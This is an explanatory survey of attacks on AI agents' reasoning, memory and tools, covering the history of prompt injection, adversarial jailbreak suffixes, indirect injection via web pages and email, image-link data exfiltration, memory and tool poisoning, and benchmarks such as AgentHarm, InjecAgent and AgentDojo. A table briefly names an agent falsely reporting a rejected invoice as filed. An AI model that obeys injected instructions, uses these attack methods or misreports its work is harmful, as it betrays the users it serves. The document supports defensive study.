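# Trustworthiness of an AI agent's reasoning core, memory and tools: attacks, failures and defences

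## The three parts of an agent and what it means to trust them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out, reads the result and continues until the task is done. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, run programs or submit an expense claim, and the model decides the order of the steps instead of following a fixed script. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which programmers use to write and change software, are well-known examples. Researchers commonly divide an agent into a reasoning core (the language model itself, which some papers call the brain), a memory and a set of tools. Researchers who study agent trustworthiness examine how far people can rely on these parts, separately and together, both when they fail by themselves and when somebody tries to turn them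 against the user.

The field is young. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies from 2022 to 2026. It explains that agents need separate study because they act straight away on the text they produce. A standalone model has little authority to change anything, so most of its failures go no further than its text unless a person or another program acts on it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which attackers used agents to reach private code repositories and users' bank accounts.

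### The loop, step by step

Suppose a small firm has an agent that can read the office mailbox, send mail and enter figures in the accounts. An employee asks it to file this week's supplier invoices. Most agents handle such a request in roughly the same way, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the details for OpenAI's Codex.

First, an ordinary program called the harness assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains a system message, a list of the available tools (with their names, descriptions and parameters), the developer's instructions, some facts about the computer and finally the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), but the model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. The prompt and the model's reply must together fit into the context window,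 the text the model can process at once.

The model then plans. It outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of the mailbox for invoices. The harness, not the model, executes the search, appends the emails to the prompt and queries the model again. The model reads the emails and requests a second tool to enter the first invoice in the accounts. This cycle repeats, perhaps for hundreds of calls, until the model produces a message for the employee instead of another request. Each new prompt contains the old one in full, so a sentence from an early email is still in the prompt when the model chooses its last action. If the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in for the conversation so far.

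Memory adds two optional steps. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe a loop in which the agent observes its environment, may retrieve something from memory, computes an action, receives feedback and may update its memory. Retrieval means selecting stored text and placing it in the context window, usually because it resembles the current request. Before opening the mailbox, the firm's agent might bring back a note that one supplier bills in euros. At the end it might save another, that the accounts program rejects invoices without a tax number. Hu and colleagues write the choice of action, for a single agent, as

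$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $Q$ is the task, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$, $m_t$ is the retrieved memory and $\pi$ is the policy, the model's way of turning inputs into actions. The employee supplies only $Q$. Anyone who can shape $o_t$ or $m_t$ influences the action without touching the request or the model.

### What memory and tools hold, and what they take on trust

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the agent has to store what it learns elsewhere. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) took its terms for agent memory from earlier models of human cognition. Working memory, or short-term memory, holds the material for the current task, and the harness builds each prompt from it. Long-term memory persists after the session ends. It includes semantic memory for facts (this supplier bills in euros), episodic memory for past experience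 (last month's filing failed over a missing tax number), and procedural memory for know-how, which is stored partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code.

Skills, stored procedures for repeatable tasks, belong to procedural memory. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), an agent facing a familiar problem retrieves the matching skill and executes it directly, bypassing slower reasoning. This saves time but removes a chance for the model to notice something odd. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* had already called writing to procedural memory "significantly riskier" than writing facts or experiences, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

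These categories are looser than they look. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls the 2023 scheme the standard reference but notes that it applies the same rules for change and expiry to facts and experiences. Facts should stand until better evidence replaces them, while passing experiences should fade. Hu and colleagues go further and treat short-term and long-term memory as two ways of using one store. A user can therefore infer little from a false entry's label about whether the entry will ever disappear. Entries also change between sessions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates what the agent keeps. After this process, a memory may no longer closely match anything a person wrote.

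Tools are the functions, services or programs that an agent calls to fetch information or to act. Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, such as the mailbox search, from execution tools, such as the one that sends mail. Either the agent's designer or an outside supplier may write a tool. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools on separate servers.

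Each part depends on the others but can do little to check them. The core relies on descriptions to pick a tool, on outputs to learn what the tool did, and on memory for entries that are true and come from an authorised source. Memory depends on what the core, or a program running beside it, saves. *MemMorph* (2026), a study of attacks through memory, notes that modern memory modules take in content automatically without verifying where it came from. Tools act on the arguments the core supplies, with the permissions the user gave the agent. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox, which limits the damage a command can do, covers only the built-in command-line tool, and that tools from MCP servers "are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails". Most of these exchanges pass through the context window as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which text is information and which is an instruction.

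### Inside and outside

In *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (March 2025), Yu, Meng and colleagues distinguish an agent's intrinsic parts (its brain, memory and tools) from its extrinsic ones (the user, other agents and the environment). The environment may be physical, such as a factory or a road, or digital, such as the web or a mailbox. The researchers collected attacks, defences and evaluation methods for most of these parts, but research on defending tools was "notably scarce", and they found no systematic way of evaluating memory.

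They also split trustworthiness into five dimensions. The definitions below follow their appendix; the failures apply them to the firm's agent.

| Dimension | Meaning in Yu and colleagues | A failure in the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harmful actions or outputs, with protection against adversaries and system failures | It enters a fraudulent invoice for payment |
| Privacy | Protecting users' data and autonomy against unauthorised access or leaks | It mails one client's prices to another |
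| Truthfulness | Producing accurate, reliable and consistent information, and keeping misinformation from spreading among agents | It reports an invoice as filed after the accounts program rejected it |
| Fairness | Treating users impartially and allocating resources equitably, without bias or discrimination | It serves one department badly because its memory holds little about that department |
| Robustness | Keeping performance stable across environments, under uncertainty and under attack | A new invoice layout makes it misread the totals |

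The dimensions overlap. Yu and colleagues treat memory poisoning (putting false or malicious content into an agent's memory) as a threat to truthfulness in their main text and to privacy in the appendix. It can threaten either, depending on what the planted text makes the agent do. Fairness gets little attention in work on attacks. For example, none of the eight security properties that Baek and colleagues use corresponds to it.

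Calling tools internal is a more serious problem. The label describes their function well, because the agent acts through them, but it also suggests that they have the same owner as the rest of the agent and serve the same interests, which is often untrue. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that tools are often third-party services and that "there are currently no mechanisms to prevent malicious API providers". (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) If a diagram places tools inside the agent's boundary, a third party's tool description enters the prompt without crossing that boundary, and it is easy to overlook the need for a check there. Memory has a milder form of the same problem, since much of what it stores came from outside the agent.

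Later work uses different divisions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, which includes the harness but does not treat memory as a separate part. Baek and colleagues record both the boundary through which an attack enters or spreads and the part it affects, instead of sorting threats into exclusive "internal" and "external" classes. A malicious web page can therefore count as an attack from the environment on the reasoning core. This scheme is better for tracing an attack, though Yu's three parts remain a convenient way to name the part that failed.

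### Who might attack, and with what

The most useful way to classify attackers is by what they control. Some control the user's message. The attacker may be the user, who wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. An input that achieves this is a jailbreak. The attacker may also be an outsider who gets malicious text into an innocent user's request. Kim and colleagues call both cases user-level.

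Other attackers control only content that the agent will read. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories. Planting instructions there in the hope that the agent will follow them is called indirect prompt injection. Kim and colleagues consider this attacker the most constrained but still highly realistic. They add that planted text can do harm without containing an instruction, as when an invoice gives a false account number.

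The memory store is harder to place. Kim and colleagues assign memory poisoning to an internal adversary with access to the agent's components, a strong assumption that they consider less practical. Two studies from May 2026 describe poisoning that does not require such access. *MemMorph* considers both an attacker who writes directly to a compromised store and one who only talks to the agent and lets it save the conversation. In *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker cannot read or write the store and controls only a document that the user gives the agent, but tries to make the agent save a false memory.

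An attacker may also supply a tool. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, describes a supply-chain attacker who distributes plugins with hidden malicious functions or compromises the public repositories from which people install them. An attacker can also mislead the agent through a tool's description alone, by hiding instructions or false claims in it, which is called tool poisoning. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) distinguishes between descriptions that overstate what a tool can do, those that distort how the agent interprets its results, and those that promote unsafe settings. Finally, someone who can influence training data may plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

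Many failures involve no attacker. Anthropic separates prompt injection from the risk that an agent misreads what the user intended, and Kim and colleagues count hallucination, in which a model invents false information, as a risk that grows when the agent acts on that information. The distinction between faults and attacks matters for testing because an attacker can study a defence and try again. However, attackers can also exploit ordinary faults. Models asked to write software sometimes name packages that do not exist, and attackers have learned to register malicious packages under the names that models invent most often.

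### One sentence in three places

Suppose one of the supplier emails asks the reader to forward all invoices to a new address, which belongs to a fraudster.

In the simplest case, the email misleads the agent once. The mailbox search returns the message, and its text enters the context window. The model mistakes the email's request for part of the employee's task and calls the tool that sends mail. The loss is limited to the invoices the agent could reach during that task. The next session starts with a fresh context, but the email is still in the mailbox, so a later search may return it again.

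Now suppose the agent saves the request as a preference, noting that this firm forwards its invoices to the new address. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes this route, in which outside text enters memory as a preference, rule or working habit and later influences which tools the agent selects. The attacker does not have to do anything more, and deleting the email no longer helps. In later sessions the core may reason sensibly from what looks like the user's own wish, because the stored note does not record who made the request. To repair the damage, someone has to find the entry and anything the agent has since derived from it.

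In the third case, the same sentence arrives in the description of an accounting tool the firm installs, rather than in an email. The description presents it as a requirement for filing. The harness puts the description into the prompt ahead of the employee's request in every session where the tool is available, even if the agent never calls it. Every other firm that installs the tool receives the sentence too. On Yu's diagram, this attack starts inside the agent.

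The email might also be legitimate. Suppose a supplier has moved its accounts office and asks for "all invoices" to be sent there, meaning only its own. If the agent reads the request too broadly and sends everyone's invoices, a filter for malicious text won't prevent the leak, because the email contains none.

### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report such attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels. In the invoice example, if the model only writes that it will forward the invoices, the attack has compromised the model. If the agent changes its plan and selects the mail tool, the attack has compromised the agent. The attack has a verified impact on the system only when the invoices leave the firm. Researchers have used "attack success rate" for outcomes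 at all three levels.

The number of tries matters as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreak methods, one with a success rate of 0.89 and the other with 0.31. The higher figure came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, the lower one from a single response. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability

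$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success in $K = 392$ attempts is 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues put unaltered harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, with a slightly different judge. Both ways of counting are valid, and the right one depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The chance of at least one success matters for a fraudster who can email the firm every day, but an attacker with a single chance is limited to the success rate of one attempt.

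A person, or more often another model, also has to judge each outcome, and the judge's errors affect the measured success rate. If the true success probability is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is the judge's true positive rate times $\alpha$ plus its false positive rate times $1-\alpha$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. One appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two. They conclude that two rates can be compared only if both are valid measurements of the same quantity. For agents, that requires at least the same attacker, number of attempts and definition of success.

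## 2022 to 2023: text the model reads can give it orders

Developers who built products on language models in 2022 relied on alignment training and a carefully worded system prompt to keep a model to its task. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text. Both seemed to work. Zou, Wang and colleagues noted in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023) that public chatbots still would not produce certain obviously inappropriate content when users asked for it directly.

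Careful wording was the first defence to fail. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3 had to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore its directions and output a taunt, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to them, with the same result. The next day the software developer Willison (2022) named the problem prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison treated it as a security flaw because programmers were already building commercial software that joined their own instructions and a stranger's text in a single string. Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. Strangers soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. Perez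 and Ribeiro (2022), as summarised in the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), called these outcomes prompt leaking and goal hijacking respectively.

### One stream of tokens

A language model estimates the probability of the next token from all the tokens before it, $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The developer's instructions, an employee's request and a supplier's email are all part of $x_{1:n}$, and nothing in the calculation restricts which of them can give the model orders. The tags that mark each message's role are part of the same input. The model has to infer whose words it is processing from their wording and position as well as the tags.

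In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell later measured how much each of these counts. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations. They then put ordinary user messages inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when an attacker plants a command in a web page. On four open models, the classifier gave these messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool output. If the models identified roles by tags alone, the probability of user text would have been close to zero.

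Claiming that the user wrote a command can also make an agent more likely to follow it. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, which sometimes stated that the user had written what followed. The agent complied in 2% of cases where the command scored lowest as user text and in 70% where it scored highest. The score still predicted success when the researchers controlled for the role that the surrounding text claimed, which makes it less likely that the framing raised compliance in some other way. The further into the prompt a token is, the less the model represents it as part of the system prompt, even if the researchers insert more system tags. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

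### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, a flaw in software that queries databases using the language SQL. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types as a username into its query, the visitor can type text that closes the query and adds a command to delete a table. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as part of the command.

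Willison hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data separately in the same way. One GPT-3 variant already had two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" By April 2023 he thought separate fields would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the language model architecture of the time.

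In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a fuller answer, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced security engineers to expect an equivalent cure. Both flaws let an attacker's data act as an instruction, but a database handles commands and values through different operations, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the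 likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

The comparison also fails on practical grounds, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads, while nobody needs a username to work as a command. For example, an employee might tell the invoice agent to follow the filing instructions in a supplier's email. Strictly separating instructions from data would block that task as well as the attack.

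### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Many people also used "prompt injection" for jailbreaks, and Willison (2024) objected in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Under Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted text to untrusted text. A jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into the model.

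The victim usually differs too. In a jailbreak the user is the adversary, whereas Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that the user in indirect prompt injection is the victim of somebody else's content. The Twitter bot fits neither description neatly, because its users typed the malicious text themselves and the startup was harmed. Kim and colleagues classify malicious text in the user's own input separately, as direct prompt injection. Usage still varies, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection if it imitates a more privileged role.

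The distinction matters for defence because safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that are harmful whoever makes them. A request to forward invoices to a new address is ordinary, and whether the agent should carry it out depends on whether it came from the employee or a fraudster. A model could therefore refuse every request of the first kind and still send the invoices to the fraudster.

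### A suffix found by search

Safety training turned out to be weaker than it looked even against the user. Jailbreaks had mostly depended on human ingenuity, and some researchers had reported that automatic search could not find reliable ones. Zou and colleagues made the search work. They left the harmful request as it was and looked for a string of tokens to append to it, such that the model would begin its reply by agreeing. Once a model has started that way, it tends to continue with the content it would otherwise have refused. For requests $q_j$ with agreeable openings $y_j^\star$, the search looks for the suffix $s$ that solves

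$$\min_s \sum_j -\log p(y_j^\star \mid q_j, s)$$

The program searches for a suffix that makes the agreeable openings as probable as possible across many requests at once. At each step, it uses the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect that probability, to shortlist replacements for tokens throughout the suffix. It then tests a sample of them and keeps the best.

The search requires access to the model's weights, so Zou and colleagues ran it on small open models. One suffix optimised on 25 requests to Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of 100 new requests to the same model, and a suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84%. More surprisingly, suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial ones whose weights the researchers had never seen. The table gives the success rates in percent over 388 harmful requests.

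| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude-1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude-2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

In the last column, the attacker could try up to four suffixes per request, and for PaLM-2 the researchers also checked eight responses instead of one. Zou and colleagues suspected that the attack transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Transfer began to fall when the search ran too long and overfitted the suffix to the source models. These figures describe models from 2023 and are now historical. They mattered because they showed that training had made refusal likely but not reliable, and that a program could find the exceptions. Zou and colleagues also warned that image recognition had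 faced the same kind of attack for years, and that engineers almost never used the best defences because they were slow, reduced accuracy and covered only narrow kinds of attack.

### Greshake and colleagues: instructions that arrive with the data

Five months before the suffix paper, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tested the attack on three kinds of application.

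The first was a set of chat applications that Greshake and colleagues built on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The applications could search, open web pages, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes in a simple memory. All the tools returned prepared material, so nothing reached a real system. The second was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. To avoid exposing the public, they put instructions in invisible comments on web pages stored on their own computer. The third was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers and draws on other files in the project.

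An attacker could get instructions into these systems by leaving them on a website or in a code repository for a search or an import to fetch, or by sending them in an email. A user might also copy text from the attacker's site and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the instructions in it. To make detection harder, the attacker could plant a short instruction that told the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a comment hidden in a mock Wikipedia page about Einstein. They also got Bing Chat to decode and obey an instruction written in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters.

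| Harm | What the planted text made the system do | Where they showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Coax users into giving their real name, then try to pass it on through a link | Own application, Bing Chat |
| Fraud | Tell users they had won a gift card and must verify their account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommend malicious links; email the planted text to the user's contacts | Bing Chat (links), own application (email) |
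| Intrusion | Fetch new orders from an attacker's mock server; save the planted text in memory and obey it again after a reset; alter code suggestions | Own application (server and memory), Copilot (code) |
| Manipulated content | Summarise search results wrongly, avoid a chosen newspaper, deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | Run slow background tasks until it timed out; corrupt its own search queries | Bing Chat |

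In one data theft session, a researcher playing a journalist asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, asked about the user's plans and work, and eventually got the user's name. It then pressed the user to open a link with the name encoded in it. The planted prompt contained an instruction to be persuasive without raising suspicion but no suggested technique or topic, which shows that an attacker could state a goal and leave the method to the model.

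Bing Chat ended a conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar text when it came from a web page. Microsoft seemed to filter only users' messages and the chatbot's replies, not the web pages the model read. Instructions from a web page usually stayed in effect for the rest of the session.

Greshake and colleagues reported that many of their prompts worked at the first attempt, which shows that the attack needed little skill. They did not measure success rates, so their results don't show how often it would succeed against varied users and pages. The Copilot result was the weakest, because the planted comments lost much of their effect inside larger programs. Even so, the demonstrations showed that an attacker no longer had to type into the application, as in 2022, but could write something that the application would later read. The email and address book tests simulated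 an agent that acts for one person but follows another's orders.

### Images and sound

Models that accept pictures and audio gave attackers more places to put instructions. Greshake and colleagues had some success with an image shown to LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that simply adding written or spoken instructions did not work in their own tests on LLaVA and PandaGPT, an open model that also accepts sound. They instead used the kind of search that Zou and colleagues used on text, adjusting an ordinary image or recording step by step until the model produced the attacker's chosen words when a user asked for a description.

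In some cases the chosen words were a phishing message. In others, the model's first reply included a statement that it would always follow a certain instruction. Because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input, that statement steered its later answers. The model could still discuss the picture sensibly. The attack also worked on a chatbot with no access to the web or email, because the user supplied the image.

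These experiments were proofs of concept. The attacker needed the model's weights, the researchers did not limit how visible the changes could be, and the user could read the poisoned first reply. But the experiments showed that checking only the written text a model receives is not a sufficient defence. Researchers have since moved on to agents. *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026) concerns audio injections against them, and its subtitle includes the words "stealthy" and "concurrent".

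### Delimiters and repeated instructions

The first defences changed only the prompt. The simplest was to put delimiters, such as quotation marks or tags, around untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* recommends a new random string each time, so that an attacker cannot guess it and fake the end of the data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the developer's instruction after the untrusted text, so that the attacker's text is not the last thing the model reads. As late as March 2024, Amazon Web Services' *Prompt engineering best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks on modern LLMs* (Cui, Ivanovic and Stuart, 2024) offered similar advice.

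Quoting untrusted input looked adequate because it was a familiar habit in other software, took little effort to add and passed the obvious test. When Goodside put the text to be translated in quotation marks and specified a format for the answer, GPT-3 translated the text instead of obeying it. Brian Mastenbrook then found an input that got around the format. Willison (2023) observed in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* that prompting was so new, unpredictable and poorly documented that people could easily assume a remedy worked when it did not. In the course forum thread *How to prevent prompt injection in chatbot example*, a learner, gilme, asked how to apply the delimiters from the lessons to a chatbot, and another member replied that they "should still help".

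They help a little, since wording and position affect how a model treats text. A random delimiter also stops an attacker from forging the boundary. But the model can still obey a sentence inside the boundary, and the instruction not to obey it is only more text in the same sequence. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) summarises later tests in which attacks tuned against prompt sandwiching succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 21% for fixed attacks.

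Some people proposed using a second model to detect injections. Marco Buono responded with an example in which the malicious text also included an instruction for the detector to report nothing, and the detector followed it. Greshake and colleagues argued that a filter too simple to follow instructions may miss an encoded attack, while a model capable of decoding the attack may also follow its instructions.

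## 2023 to 2024: tools turn false instructions into actions

The Twitter bot that strangers hijacked in 2022 could do little worse than post embarrassing replies. During 2023 developers connected similar models to mailboxes, payment services and programs that run code, so a misled model could move money or delete files. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites attacks on OpenAI plugins in which attackers inserted phishing links, leaked conversation histories and stole code from GitHub.

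### Five stages of a tool call

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes an agent's cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the agent's state. The table applies these four stages to the invoice agent and adds a separate stage for filling in the tool's parameters, because an attacker can corrupt a value without changing the plan or the tool.

| Stage | What normally happens | What an attacker can corrupt |
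|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model works out the steps for filing invoices | A planted email adds a step, such as forwarding them |
| Selection | The model picks a tool for the next step | The model picks the attacker's tool, or a mail tool the task does not need |
| Parameters | The model fills in payee, amount and account | The payment goes to the fraudster's account |
| Execution | The harness runs the call | The call exploits a flaw in the tool's own code |
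| Reading the result | The output enters the context window | False or missing data distorts the next plan |

Planning is open to attack because the agent revises its plan as it reads. In one InjecAgent case, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one "review" is an instruction to book an appointment. At the tool selection stage, an attacker may try to get a malicious tool chosen by describing it attractively. Researchers examined this method closely from 2025.

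A corrupted parameter is harder to spot, since the agent uses the right tool for the right purpose. Missing parameters can distort a test. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write attacks and found that about 30% left out a detail the tool required. One told the agent to sell bitcoin without naming the currency to sell it for. The agent would have had to ask for the currency, so the attack would have failed even if the agent hadn't resisted it. The researchers therefore added the missing details by hand.

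Attackers can exploit ordinary software flaws when an agent executes the model's output. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution in 11 frameworks. An outsider who cannot reach such a flaw directly may be able to reach it by misleading the model. Dehghantanha therefore argues that engineers should treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and validate its output before anything runs. A false result also stays in the prompt and can affect every later step.

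### When an outsider misdirects the tools

Yu and colleagues distinguish tool manipulation from tool abuse. In tool manipulation, an attacker interferes with a step of the tool call so that the agent does something harmful or reveals sensitive information. In tool abuse, someone uses the agent's tools to attack others. The user is typically the victim in manipulation, much as in prompt injection, and the attacker in abuse, much as in jailbreaks.

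*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) exploited image display, a tool that few people would consider dangerous. When the model writes an image link, some chat products automatically fetch the image from that address and display it. If the model puts a user's personal details into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker receives them when the product requests the image. Fu and colleagues searched for text that would trigger this behaviour but look like gibberish to a person. As in the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, they needed a model's weights to find the text and then tried it on commercial products.

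They tested one such text on Mistral's LeChat, once for each of 25 conversations containing personal details, and report a success rate of nearly 80%. The model formed the tool call correctly more than 90% of the time. In local tests, about 80% of the terms it extracted were personal details, but it captured only about half of the details in a conversation, so the success rate does not mean that the attacker obtained 80% of the user's data. Another text that had worked locally extracted nothing useful from ChatGLM, perhaps because ChatGLM ran a different, larger model than the one they had used in their search.

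The search for optimised text made more difference on some models than on others. On Mistral's open model, a plain-language request to leak keywords produced a correctly formed call 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the optimised text. On GLM-4, the plain request never produced a correct image link, while the optimised text did so 90% of the time.

An attacker who controls a tool's output can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (2024) examined question-answering systems built on GPT-3.5 and Gemini that drew on weather, encyclopaedia and news services. The researchers inserted adversarial content into the services' responses, replaced key facts with false ones, or deleted key facts. These systems only answered questions, but an agent that books travel or pays suppliers would act on the same false data. Deletion is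 particularly hard for a filter to catch because it leaves no suspicious text.

### When the user is the attacker

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested tool abuse with 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Variants with fewer details or with a hint about the first tool brought the total to 440. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. To succeed, the agent has to search, open a page, find the right address and send a suitable email.

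The tools are harmless imitations, and programmed checks award partial credit for each part of the task, such as calling the tools in the right order. A language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether the email really requests a passport. The harm score therefore measures competence as well as willingness. The researchers also recorded refusals and tried a jailbreak template for chatbots, which they had adapted mostly by tuning it on a single example.

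| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o refused fewer than half of the harmful tasks even without a jailbreak, and Mistral Large 2 refused almost none. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that training to refuse in conversation may not fully carry over to agents. The jailbreak did not make the agents less capable. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the tasks.

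A system prompt encouraging refusal reduced GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak from 72.7% to 9.5% but barely changed Mistral's. The researchers had tuned the jailbreak template without that prompt, so an attacker who anticipated the prompt might do better. They also warn that the imitation tools make the tasks easier and less realistic, so the scores are a proxy for real harm.

### Simulated and executable tools

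Researchers could not safely test such attacks on real bank accounts, so they needed substitutes for the tools. Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu in 2023, which uses one language model to simulate the tools and another to judge whether the agent behaved safely. ToolEmu covers accidental harm, where a well-meaning user's instructions leave something out. Simulation lets researchers cover many tools without programming each one, and Zhan and colleagues later drew on ToolEmu's 330 tools in 36 toolkits.

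Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, accept that this approach scales better but consider it unsuitable for testing prompt injection, because the planted text might also fool the model that simulates the tools or the one that judges the outcome. A successful attack could then receive a good safety score.

InjecAgent, published in March 2024, used mostly prewritten tool responses. Zhan and colleagues combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases, and tested 30 agents. Each case began after the agent had fetched the poisoned content, and tested whether it then carried out the attacker's instruction. GPT-4, prompted to reason and act in steps, did so in 24% of cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase told it to disregard earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool use complied in about 7% of cases with or without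 the phrase. Attempts to steal data failed mainly at the first of two steps, retrieving the data. The prompted GPT-4 retrieved it in 33% of cases, and then almost always sent it to the attacker.

These tests were static because the attack text and timing were fixed. The poisoned field contained only the attacker's instruction, whereas a real attacker might hide it in a genuine review. Zhan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and the risk that developers would filter out the stock phrase used in the tests.

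AgentDojo followed in June 2024 with executable tools. Its 74 tools are working functions that read and change the state of four mock environments: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent has to find its own way through the task, which can take up to 18 calls, and may or may not come across the planted text. Within each environment, the researchers paired every user task with every attacker task:

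$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

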